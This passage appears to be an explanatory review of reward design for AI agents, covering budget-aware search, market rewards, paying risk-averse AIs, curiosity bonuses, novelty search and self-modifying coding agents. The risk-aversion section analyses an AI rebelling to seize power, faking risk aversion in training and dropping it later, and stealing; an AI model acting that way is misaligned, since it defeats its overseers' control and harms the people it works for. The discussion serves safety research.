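Raising the limit from 30 to 100 calls hardly changed how much the standard agent searched, because it stopped when it thought it had an answer or was stuck. The agent that could see its budget matched the best standard result at 31% lower cost. The standard agent with ten calls had the lowest cost per correct answer, but the additional correct answers from the agent that could see its budget cost only about 64 cents each, so that agent is the better choice for anyone who values a correct answer at more than that.

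The researchers then built a fuller system, BATS, which plans around the remaining budget, checks each proposed answer, and decides whether to continue its current line of search or start again. With 100 calls per tool, it raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%. Much of the gain came from using calls that the standard agent didn't use, since a version that stopped at its first verified answer reached only 18.7%.

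None of these agents was trained, so the experiment doesn't test a reward. But it does suggest that a reward for thrift can't teach an agent to ration its calls well if the agent has no way of knowing how many remain.

### Markets as a source of reward

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Eric Baum built Hayek, a learning system in which money was the reward. The system, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, held a population of small programs that competed to solve block-stacking puzzles. At each step the programs bid for the right to act. The winner paid its bid to the program that had acted before it, made its move, kept any reward the move earned, and collected the next winner's bid. Programs that ran out of money disappeared, while rich ones produced modified copies of themselves.

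A program that bought a half-built tower for 3 and sold it for 5 made a profit of 2, even if the puzzle was far from finished. The price acts like the potential in Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping bonus, but the bidders set it, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. Baum argued that everything must have an owner and that trading must not create money, because otherwise programs can grow rich without helping to solve the problem. Baum reported in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999) that Hayek learned to solve more complex block puzzles than earlier learning programs had.

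### Paying an agent that avoids risk

Hayek's money had no value outside the system. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes paying AI systems in real money or computing time that they may spend as they like, subject to safety checks. They worry that an AI with goals its developers never intended has little to lose by rebelling. Payment gives it something to lose, but the amount needed could be absurdly large. For example, an AI that values every dollar equally and thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing everything would refuse any offer below half of everything.

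They therefore want to train AIs for which extra resources matter less and less. Their ideal is the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth and α sets how strongly it avoids risk. With α = 0.01, a sure $40 is worth 1 − exp(−0.4) = 0.330. A half-chance of $100 is worth 0.5 × (1 − exp(−1)) = 0.316. The AI takes the $40, although the gamble pays $50 on average.

Utility can never exceed 1, so beyond a few hundred dollars the size of a prize hardly matters and the AI mostly compares probabilities. If it estimates a 50% chance of successful rebellion and a 51% chance that people will pay as promised, an offer of about $394 is enough to keep it cooperating. For an AI that discounts future payments by 10% a year, that is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. With this function, an AI's choices between gambles don't depend on how much it already owns, so it wouldn't take more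 risks as it got richer.

One way to train such an AI is to leave the reward function alone and attach payments to it, which Thornley and MacAskill call payment-augmented reinforcement learning. Suppose the agent has wealth A and has just earned a reward r. The payment P should raise its utility in proportion to the reward:

u(A + P) − u(A) = βr

The constant β sets the size of the payments. Substituting the utility function gives

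exp(−αA) − exp(−α(A + P)) = βr

and dividing by exp(−αA) and solving for P gives the payment rule:

P = −(1/α) × ln(1 − βr × exp(αA))

The full rule also discounts later rewards and payments. A negative reward produces a fine. As with shaping bonuses, the intermediate terms cancel when the changes in utility are summed over an episode, so the agent's final utility equals its starting utility plus β times its return. Average utility therefore ranks all policies in the same order as average return.

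With α = 0.01, β = 0.1 and no starting wealth, the first reward of 1 brings a payment of $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth $69.31. The payments grow because each dollar adds less utility than the one before. A tenth reward would have to raise utility to 1, which no payment can do, so a longer task needs a smaller β.

Under the rule, an agent that tries to earn the most money can get less reward on average. Suppose the agent can choose between a certain return of 4 and a 50% chance of 7. The certain return pays $51, while the gamble pays $60 on average. An agent that maximised its expected dollars would gamble, but training would discourage this because the gamble's average return is only 3.5.

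But an agent that ignored the payments and pursued reward would do just as well as one with the intended attitude to money. As Mallen and Shlegeris argue, training can't select between motives that produce the same behaviour. The plan to buy the agent's cooperation depends on the agent caring about money. Payments can discourage the wrong attitude to money, but they don't guarantee that the agent will care about it at all.

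The rule also assumes that training maximises average return. TTT-Discover's entropic objective favours variable results over steady ones, so a designer who wanted both record results and risk aversion would need a different payment formula. In principle the two can coexist. Thornley and MacAskill compare the arrangement to a hedge fund, which pays its traders so that people who are cautious with their own money take risks with the fund's.

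### From small gambles to large ones

An agent learns nothing about risk from payments when an episode has only two possible returns. If passing a test earns 1 and failing earns 0, any agent that prefers more money to less will try to pass, whatever its attitude to risk. Much of the reinforcement learning on mathematics and code rewards agents this way.

Thornley and MacAskill reply that most training setups already add length penalties or other adjustments, which make the choice between a short attempt and a longer one that is more likely to succeed a real gamble. They also suggest letting the agent bet on its own success, and they expect future tasks to have more graded rewards.

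A more serious difficulty is that developers can afford to train only on small gambles, and nobody can safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested how well risk aversion learned on small gambles generalizes to much larger ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on choices between gambles with prizes of at most $100. They then asked it to choose between a modest reward for cooperating and an astronomically large but less likely one for rebelling.

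| Training on small gambles | Chose to cooperate at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2.45% |
| Imitating risk-averse answers | about 65% |
| A method called tie training | about 67% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | about 46% |

This effect is surprisingly large, given that the stakes differed by up to 98 orders of magnitude. It also appeared in larger and smaller models and in models from other developers. The lesson partly carried over to gambles with computing time or human lives, and learning it didn't significantly reduce the model's general knowledge.

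It is still far too weak as a safeguard, because even the best method left the model choosing rebellion about a third of the time. An agent with a 67% chance of cooperating at each of ten independent opportunities would cooperate at all ten only 2% of the time. The model was also answering written questions, and it had no hidden goal that a real takeover would have served. An AI with such a goal might imitate risk aversion during training and drop it later. Thornley and MacAskill hope to instil risk aversion before an AI can deceive in this way, since the behaviour is simple and seems quick to learn.

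### Does payment encourage acquiring resources?

Showing an agent a payment after every success seems likely to teach it to want money. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an AI with no interest in resources might be safer. But they doubt that anyone can build one, because resources help with almost any goal and many training tasks already reward acquiring them, so they would rather shape an AI's desire for resources than try to prevent it. They also argue that 10 cents a day adds little to the power of a system that may already be running companies, and that a risk-averse AI would be reluctant to put its savings into risky investments.

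This is a reasonable case for paying an AI that already wants resources. It is weaker for an agent that otherwise wouldn't want them much, because the payments might create the desire they are meant to satisfy. Diminishing returns don't remove that desire, because another dollar always has some value under this utility function, whereas a capped score gives no reward for going past the cap.

Strong risk aversion can also make petty theft more attractive. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With α = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09. With α = 0.1, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 and stealing 0.63, so the AI steals. Thornley and MacAskill recognise this and warn against setting α too high. Lowering α avoids the problem but raises the offer needed for cooperation, from $394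 at α = 0.01 to about $3.94 million at α = 0.000001.

Researchers could settle part of the question by training two copies of a model in the same environments, showing the payments to only one of them, and comparing how often each takes money or computing time that its task doesn't require.

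## Rewarding curiosity and new information

Penalizing an agent for each experiment discourages waste, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to pick the experiment that would teach it most. An intrinsic reward for reaching or learning something new can provide that reason. The difficulty is defining "new" so that the agent can't keep collecting the reward from things that aren't worth knowing.

### Counts and prediction errors

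The simplest method counts how often the agent has been in each state:

r = β / √N(s)

The reward for visiting state s is β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to s and β sets the size of the reward. The first visit earns β, and the hundredth earns β/10. The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty in an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations.

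Counting works in a small maze, but a camera image or a paragraph of text hardly ever repeats exactly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, get round this for language models with a method based on coin flips. Each time the agent meets a state, the program flips d coins, scores them +1 or −1, and trains a neural network to predict the results from the state. Since the flips are random, the network's best answer is the average of the flips it has seen for that state. After N visits, the square of that average is 1/N on average, so

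(1/d) × ‖f(s)‖² ≈ 1 / N(s)

where ‖f(s)‖² is the sum of the squares of the network's d outputs. Similar states produce similar outputs, so the network gives a rough count even for a state that the agent has never met exactly.

Another approach is to reward the agent for being wrong. The agent trains a model to predict what will follow each action, and earns

r = −log p(s′ | s, a)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the state s′ that actually followed action a in state s. Familiar places become predictable and stop earning reward. With images, programs usually measure the squared distance between the predicted and actual result instead.

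### The noisy television

Suppose the maze contains a television that switches to one of eight channels at random whenever the agent presses a button. The agent can never predict the next channel, so each press keeps earning a reward of ln 8, or about 2.08. Everything else in the maze becomes predictable, so the agent ends up at the television.

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average prediction error is the sum of randomness that no model could predict and the information that the observation gives about how the world works. Only the information shrinks as the agent learns.

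Random network distillation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2018, avoids predicting the future:

r = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

f is a network with fixed random weights, and f̂ is a second network that learns to copy its outputs. f̂ copies them well for familiar images and poorly for new ones. Both networks receive the same image, so randomness doesn't contribute to the error, and the eight channels stop producing reward once f̂ has learned them. A screen of static that never shows the same picture twice could still keep rewarding the agent, and an exact count would have the same problem.

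Learning progress rewards the improvement in a prediction instead of its error:

r = log p_after(s′) − log p_before(s′)

The two probabilities come from the model after and before it learns from s′. Information gain goes further and measures how far the observation moved the agent's beliefs:

r = D_KL( p(θ | history, s′) ‖ p(θ | history) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old. θ represents facts about how the world works, such as how often each channel appears. The table shows the reward for one press if the agent estimates those frequencies by counting, starting from one imaginary sighting of each channel. By the later press, it has seen each channel 100 times.

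| Reward | First press | After 800 presses |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count, β = 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Prediction error | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Learning progress | 0.58 | 0.009 |
| Information gain | 0.36 | 0.004 |

Learning progress solves the problem of noise, though it exceeds the information gain because it tests the model on the observation the model has just learned from. It is also hard to estimate because it is the difference between two uncertain numbers. To measure it, the agent has to update its model after every step. A model too weak to learn a real pattern makes no progress on it, so the agent gets no more reward for the pattern than for noise. Memorising a telephone directory also counts as progress, because the directory is new and learnable, even though it is useless.

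Information gain shares that last weakness and is usually impossible to compute exactly, because it needs a probability for every way the world might be. Elmoznino and colleagues looked for a cheap substitute. They trained a sequence model on many simulated worlds until it could adapt its predictions to a new one from the observations in its input, without changing its weights. Their reward for an observation s_t is the help it gives with later predictions:

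r_t = Σ [ log ρ(s_t′ | earlier observations) − log ρ(s_t′ | the same, with s_t hidden) ]

The sum runs over every later observation s_t′, and ρ is the sequence model's probability.

Elmoznino and colleagues tested their reward on estimating an unknown function, playing the code-breaking game Mastermind and discovering the rules of a potion-mixing game. In the two games, agents rewarded for prediction error did about as well as the others when there was no noise. Those agents did worse than agents acting at random in all three tasks when there was noise, while Elmoznino and colleagues' reward still worked.

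They also proved that no reward computed from a finite number of the model's predictions is unbiased in every world where one step changes the next, as when a chemistry agent keeps heating the same sample. The substitute does approach the true information gain over a long series of trials that don't affect one another, such as experiments that each start with fresh reagents.

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, rewards control instead of knowledge:

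E(s) = max I(a; s′ | s)

I is the mutual information between the agent's action and the state that follows, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. An agent that can reliably enter any of eight rooms has an empowerment of ln 8, and one locked in a cell has zero. The random television adds nothing, because the button doesn't determine the channel. A television with a working remote control adds empowerment even if the programmes are dull. This reward also encourages an agent to gain control over its surroundings whether or not its task requires it, which is undesirable in a powerful system.

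### Curiosity in games, 2017 to 2020

Researchers first showed what these rewards could do in video games. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with prediction error as its only reward, and it learned to get through about 30% of the first level. To filter out irrelevant noise, the agent predicted only the image features that helped identify its last action. A larger 2018 study of 54 environments found that curiosity alone often led to good scores. However, learning slowed drastically when the researchers put a television with a remote control in a maze.

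The hardest test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires a long sequence of exact moves before the first points. Random network distillation averaged 8,152 points there in 2018, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably reach, it began jumping back and forth over a moving skull, because dangerous moments were rare in its experience and still earned a bonus. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, which combined random network distillation with a memory of the states visited in the current game, beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games.

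Games make curiosity rewards look more effective than they would be in scientific work, because games contain little randomness and their designers put points where an explorer will find them. Scientific datasets contain plenty of noise, and the surprises in them may not be valuable.

### Surprise as a reward for science

AutoDiscovery (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, *AUTODISCOVERY*, 2025) chooses its own scientific questions. The user supplies a dataset but no research goal. Language models then propose a hypothesis, write and run Python code to test it, and interpret the output. The system earns a reward when a result changes what the language model believes.

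To measure a belief, the program asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the result. With k₀ "true" answers before and k₁ after, the beliefs are

prior = Beta(1 + k₀, 1 + n − k₀)

posterior = Beta(1 + k₀ + k₁, 1 + 2n − k₀ − k₁)

Beta(a, b) is a distribution over probabilities with mean a/(a + b), and it narrows as a and b grow. Bayesian surprise is the divergence of the posterior from the prior, and it counts only if the mean crosses 0.5 between prior and posterior.

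Suppose the model answers "true" 2 times out of 10 before the experiment and 9 times out of 10 after it. The belief moves from Beta(3, 9) to Beta(12, 10), and its mean rises from 0.25 to 0.55. The surprise is about 2.43 nats, a unit of information in which learning the result of a fair coin toss gives 0.69. If the model instead answered "true" 7 times after the experiment, the posterior would be Beta(10, 12), with a mean of 0.45, and the finding would earn no reward.

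The posterior includes the earlier answers because the model abandons its prior too readily. OpenAI's GPT-4o initially gave a belief of 0.96 that health strongly predicts lifespan. After the model read 25 statements for the claim and 25 against, its new answers alone gave 0.51. Combining them with the earlier answers gave 0.74.

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on the experiments above it. To decide where to add the next, it looks for a high value of

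(surprises in the branch / visits to the branch) + C × √(2 ln N_parent / N)

N is the number of visits to the branch, and N_parent is the number of visits to the hypothesis above it. The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second, as in TTT-Discover's rule, favours less-visited ones. The constant C sets the balance between the two terms. In the original version, each surprise counted as 1, however large. A revision in February 2026 replaced this with a graded reward based on the change in the mean, because many informative results had fallen just short of the threshold.

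Agarwal and colleagues let the system test 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and finance. It found 5–29% more surprises than simpler ways of searching and did best on 17 of the 21. All the methods used the same reward, so the result supports the tree search but doesn't show that the findings are valuable. When a reasoning model, OpenAI's o4-mini, replaced GPT-4o, a greedy search did just as well as the tree search.

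A human study is more informative about the reward. Agarwal and colleagues compared four rewards by asking people with master's degrees or doctorates in technical subjects to assess findings from searches that used each one.

| Reward for the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 73% | 79% |
| Asking the model if it is surprised | 11% | 76% | 80% |
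| Asking the model if it is interested | 15% | 74% | 78% |
| Asking the model if the finding is useful | 21% | 73% | 78% |

About two-thirds of the results AutoDiscovery flagged as surprising also surprised people, a far higher share than with the other rewards. The researchers call these people domain experts, but they recruited them online, and some knew little about the dataset they assessed. In the other two columns, people found the surprising results no more interesting or useful than the rest. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search, but the ratings could also mean that a result can overturn a belief without mattering much.

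### Surprise from a flawed experiment

A wrong result can change a belief as much as a right one. Suppose a survey records missing incomes as −999, and educated people decline to answer more often. If the code treats those entries as real incomes, its output could suggest that education makes people poorer, and the system would count this as a discovery.

An experiment can also be too small to detect a real effect. If the code tests a well-established claim on a subgroup of 20 people, it may miss the effect, and the model's belief in the claim may fall below 0.5. AutoDiscovery's surprises more often moved the model from belief to disbelief than the reverse, so weak tests of sound claims are a particular concern. Running hundreds of tests on one dataset also adds false positives. At the usual 5% threshold, 500 tests of effects that don't exist would produce about 25.

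Team members who checked 175 experiments on one dataset judged that the code faithfully carried out the plan in 98% of them. Selecting for surprise concentrates the few remaining errors. Suppose 2% of experiments are flawed, half of the flawed ones overturn a belief, and only 5% of the sound ones do. Flawed experiments would then produce 17% of the surprises. The tree search could make this worse by returning to a branch where the same mistake keeps producing surprises. A simple precaution is to withhold the reward until a separately written analysis finds the same effect in data the first analysis didn't use.

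Some surprises come from sound experiments but add nothing new. AutoDiscovery asked the model for its prior belief in each hypothesis without showing it what earlier experiments had found, so a close variant of an old discovery could earn the reward again. In a follow-up study, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), specialists judged that earlier findings were already relevant to 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

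The researchers then showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior. The average number of surprises in 200 hypotheses fell from 85 to 53. But using this stricter measure as the reward didn't help the search find more of the surprises that still counted. The reward influenced which branch the program extended, but the program still picked at random from the hypotheses waiting on that branch.

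A better reward is of little use if the step that picks the next experiment ignores it. Changing that step led to 31% more surprises by the stricter measure. The new version skips any hypothesis for which earlier findings alone shift the model's belief by more than 0.2, and favours the remaining hypotheses least like anything already tested.

### Curiosity bonuses in reasoning training

Other researchers have added curiosity to the training of language models on problems with checkable answers. Zhang and colleagues use the coin-flip count to reward unusual passages of reasoning. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward answers that the model itself found unlikely:

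B = −(1/T) × Σ log π(oₜ | question, earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and π is the probability that the model gave to each token oₜ. They add the bonus to the ordinary reward r, subject to a cap:

R = r + ω × min(|r| / κ, αB)

The weight ω shrinks during training, α scales the bonus, and κ limits it to a fraction of the ordinary reward. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, κ is 3 and ω is 1, an unusual right answer can earn up to 1.33 and an unusual wrong one at most −0.67. The bonus favours unfamiliar correct answers and leaves confident mistakes with the largest penalty, but it can't make a wrong answer score above a right one.

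Their second method attaches several predictors to the network that predicts rewards in proximal policy optimisation and trains them on different samples of the data. It then rewards the model for reaching places where the predictors disagree. The table shows average accuracy in mathematics. The two studies used different models and tests, so results are comparable only within each row.

| Bonus | Training method | Without bonus | With bonus |
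|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip count | GRPO | 40.5% | 42.2% |
| Coin-flip count | DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 42.2% | 44.9% |
| Unlikely answers | GRPO | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| Disagreement among 16 predictors | Proximal policy optimisation | 46.5% | 48.6% |

The gains are modest but consistent in direction. There is also some evidence that the bonus preserves variety. Zhang and colleagues' starting model solved 53% of the 2025 AIME problems at least once in 256 attempts per problem. Ordinary GRPO lowered this to 50%, while GRPO with the bonus raised it to 60%, though the two methods differed by only three problems.

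In experiments by Dai and colleagues, a curiosity bonus helped the model only when the bonus was reduced during training. With the bonus at full weight throughout, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. Keeping the bonus strong early on and then cutting it abruptly worked best. Such bonuses can change which policy is best, because they lack the special form that prevents this in reward shaping.

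Language models can also collect curiosity bonuses for useless output, a version of the noisy-television problem. Zhang and colleagues therefore filter out bonuses for pointless repetition, unnecessary code and rare characters. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) describes a similar bonus with a penalty that stops a few extremely unlikely tokens from dominating it. Dai and colleagues first tried counting similar answers, but their method put most of the reasoning into a few neighbouring groups, so it could barely distinguish different approaches.

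CURIO adds an exploration bonus to TTT-Discover that rewards errors in predicting the language model's internal state. A small network predicts the next state from the current one and the token the model chose. The bonus depends on the prediction error and applies only where the model chose a token other than its most likely one. On a Hadamard matrix problem, the bonus raised the average score of a 235-billion-parameter model from 0.785 to 0.928.

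Too much curiosity did harm here too, since the largest bonus weight did worse than no bonus on some tasks in tests with a 14-billion-parameter model. Feng and colleagues chose the weight for most tasks from the results on those same tasks, which probably makes the bonus look more effective than it is. They also warn that a large prediction error doesn't prove an idea is new, since the small network may just be weak.

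These methods do little for problems the model never solves, where exploration matters most. CURIO discards any group of attempts that all receive the same reward, and Zhang and colleagues' cap reduces the bonus to zero in such a group. Dai and colleagues' bonus also vanishes if a wrong answer scores 0, because it is capped at a fraction of the ordinary reward. If a wrong answer scores −1, the bonus survives, but in a group of failures it is the only difference between attempts, so GRPO would magnify it to the strength the task reward usually has. The caps stop a model from pursuing novelty for its own sake, but they also prevent the bonus from replacing a missing task reward.

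### Whether sampling counts as curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents explore at random and should not be called curious. A language model's weights are fixed once training ends, so more random sampling, more attempts or a tree search produce more varied output but don't change how the model turns text into predictions. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the paper, proposed learning progress as a reward in 1991.

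One paper sets five conditions for curiosity. The first four are enough for an agent that investigates a question someone else has chosen, and the paper proposes a behavioural test for each.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Predict how the environment will respond | The agent states the outcome before acting, and researchers score the prediction |
| Improve the predictions through interaction | Errors on unseen cases fall more than for an agent that made no observations |
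| Choose actions in order to learn | Between equally useful actions, the agent prefers the more informative one, but not after researchers remove the intrinsic reward |
| Keep what it learned | Accuracy survives clearing the context window, but not clearing the agent's stored memory as well |
| Choose what to investigate | None proposed |

Dai and colleagues' bonus for unlikely answers fails the first condition because it measures the model's own text rather than the world's response. CURIO appears to fail for the same reason, since its small network predicts the language model's internal states. AlphaEvolve does not meet the fifth condition because people supply both the problem and the score.

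Amayuelas and colleagues treat AutoDiscovery more favourably. It decides what to test next based on what it expects to learn, and it chooses its own questions, though only within datasets that people provide. The follow-up study makes the original system look weaker on the second condition. The system's earlier findings influenced which hypotheses it proposed but not its priors, so its predictions could not improve with experience. Showing the model related findings first partly fixes this.

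The main reply is that an agent can learn inside its context window. As it reads the results of its experiments, its predictions can become more accurate even though its weights never change. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions, but they answer that the agent still doesn't choose actions for what they would teach it, and that it loses what it learned when the observations leave the window. They argue that changing the prompting or sampling can't fix either failure.

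That last claim seems too strong. A developer could prompt an agent to list rival hypotheses, predict each experiment's result under each hypothesis, run the experiment that best separates them, and save its conclusions to a file. Such an agent might pass all four tests with frozen weights. Amayuelas and colleagues themselves say that WorldLLM, a system that revises written hypotheses without changing its weights, meets the first four conditions. In that system, rewarding prediction error worked better than rewarding learning progress, which was harder to estimate.

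Their claims about how agents behave today are better supported. They cite a 2026 study by Engländer and colleagues, which found that language-model agents often discover useful information in their environment and then fail to act on it.

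## Rewarding variety in open-ended search

Curiosity bonuses usually supplement a reward for doing the task. A more radical proposal is to stop rewarding progress towards the goal and reward only results that differ from earlier ones. Proponents argue that many goals are deceptive, meaning that the route to them passes through results that look worse. In a Chinese finger trap, for example, pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the trap, and the wearer has to push them together first. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring results discards the intermediate results it needs to reach such goals.

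### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested this idea on a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steers the robot. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of networks, copies the highest-scoring ones with random changes, and repeats. The conventional score is

f = b − d

where d is the robot's distance from the goal at the end of its run and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. The maze has dead ends close to the goal, and the real route goes through places that are farther away.

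Novelty search ignores the goal and scores each result x by how far it is from its neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

The sum runs over the k most similar results, μ₁ to μₖ, drawn from the current population and an archive. A result enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold. In the maze, a result is the robot's stopping point, and "dist" is the squared distance between two stopping points.

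Suppose k is 3 and b is 100. One robot stops in a dead end 10 units from the goal, and its nearest neighbours are earlier robots that stopped 1, 2 and 3 units away. Its conventional score is 90 and its novelty is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. Another robot gets partway along the route to the goal and stops 40 units short, with its nearest neighbours 20, 25 and 30 units away. Its conventional score is 60, but its novelty is about 642.

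| Score | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random number | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than assigning random scores. On the medium maze, it worked every time but took an average of 56,334 trials, compared with 18,274 for novelty search.

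Novelty search succeeds here partly because an enclosed maze has a limited number of places to stop. Lehman and Stanley also removed two outer walls, which let the robot wander into the empty space outside. It could then always stop somewhere new without learning anything about the maze, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness did no better, with 2 successes.

### Keeping the best of each kind

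Quality-diversity algorithms keep the objective but make each design compete only with similar ones. The best-known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe as follows:

1. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features that designs may differ in, then divides the range of each feature into intervals. Together, the intervals form a grid of cells.
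2. The program generates some random designs and puts each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, it keeps the best.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a randomly altered copy of the design there.
4. It measures the copy's features and performance.
5. If the copy's cell is empty, or holds a worse design, the copy goes in. Otherwise the program discards it. It then returns to step 3.

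Suppose an engineer wants fast walking robots and chooses height and weight as the features. After a while, the grid might contain these top speeds in metres per second:

| | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Medium height | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Tall | empty | 2.2 | 1.9 |

The program picks the short robot of medium weight and produces a tall, light copy that walks at 1.2 metres per second. MAP-Elites keeps the copy because the cell for tall, light robots is empty, whereas an ordinary search would reject it for being slower than its parent. The program would discard a tall, heavy robot that walked at 1.7 metres per second, even though it would be faster than this copy, because the cell for tall, heavy robots already holds one that walks at 1.9.

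The tall, light robot may be two changes away from a design that beats 3.0. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better designs for each cell than separate searches did, because a good design for one cell often descends from a design in another. They describe their own results as preliminary. The finished grid is also useful in itself because it shows the engineer how much slower a lighter robot would be. Some cells may stay empty because no such design is possible or because the search didn't find one.

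### Generating the problems as well

Variety can also come from changing the task. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, describe a system that invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker while training walkers to cross them. It starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, and repeats three steps:

- It makes new courses by randomly altering existing ones, for instance by widening the gaps or raising the stumps.
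- It trains each walker on its own course.
- It tries walkers on each other's courses, and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

POET alters a course only once its walker scores at least 200, which usually means that the walker reaches the end. A new course qualifies if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that it is neither too hard nor too easy. POET gives priority to courses unlike those it already has, and when it has too many, it removes the oldest.

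To see whether this detour was necessary, the researchers trained new walkers directly on each of three hard courses that POET had solved. A score of 230 counts as solving a course. The best of five direct attempts scored 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. Walkers lose 100 points for falling, so these had learned to stand still in front of the first difficult obstacle. The paper also reports that POET solved many courses that a curriculum leading straight to the target could not, and that moving walkers between courses was essential.

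These results are good evidence that useful stepping stones are hard to predict. But they do not show that POET could solve a course that somebody else had designed, because POET chose its own problems and the comparison used courses on which it had succeeded.

A system like this can also produce trivial novelty without end. For example, a gap of 1.01 metres is different from a gap of 1 metre, and a walker can learn to cross it. Rewarding learning progress doesn't fully solve this, because many learnable tasks are pointless. *OMNI* (2023) therefore uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, on the grounds that such models have absorbed a sense of what people find worthwhile from human writing. In a later version, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a model writes new tasks as code. The system then retrieves the most similar tasks from its archive, and a model judges whether the new task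 is interesting compared with them. Retrieving only a few similar tasks avoids having to fit the whole archive into the model's input.

The model's taste limits how well the filter works. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) told a small language model to be curious and let it choose its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker and several programs that test for perfect numbers, all common exercises in training data. It also repeated tasks that it had not recorded. This agent had no separate filter, and a larger model would probably do better, but the experiment shows that a language model left to itself may choose typical tasks. AutoDiscovery's human study offers similar evidence, since asking the model what was interesting worked hardly better than rewarding surprise.

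### Agents that rewrite their own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system that tests each change on a benchmark instead. The system starts with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model with fixed weights and the code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and a second language model reads the record of a task the agent failed and suggests an improvement. The agent then edits its own code to make the change. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

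The chance of choosing agent i as a parent is proportional to

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

where αᵢ is the share of benchmark tasks it solves and nᵢ is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so it is almost three times as likely to be chosen. Even a childless agent that solves only 20% gets 0.05. The formula doesn't measure whether the agents' code differs. It produces variety by spreading the search across many branches.

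After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included a tool for editing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best. The final SWE-bench agent's lineage includes two agents that scored worse than their parents.

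Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with simpler versions. The Polyglot figures in this table come from the 50 tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

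Removing the archive nearly eliminated the improvement. But that version had to build on its latest working agent even after a bad change, so its failure mainly shows that a search needs to be able to return to earlier agents. The version that always modifies the best agent is a fairer test of variety, and it achieved about two-thirds of the full system's gain on both benchmarks. The evidence for the remaining third is weaker, because the difference on Polyglot is four tasks out of 50 and each simpler version appears to have had only one run. The full system scored consistently over three Polyglot runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. On SWE-bench, the full system cost about $22,000, while the versions without an archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each, so some of its advantage over them may come from spending more.

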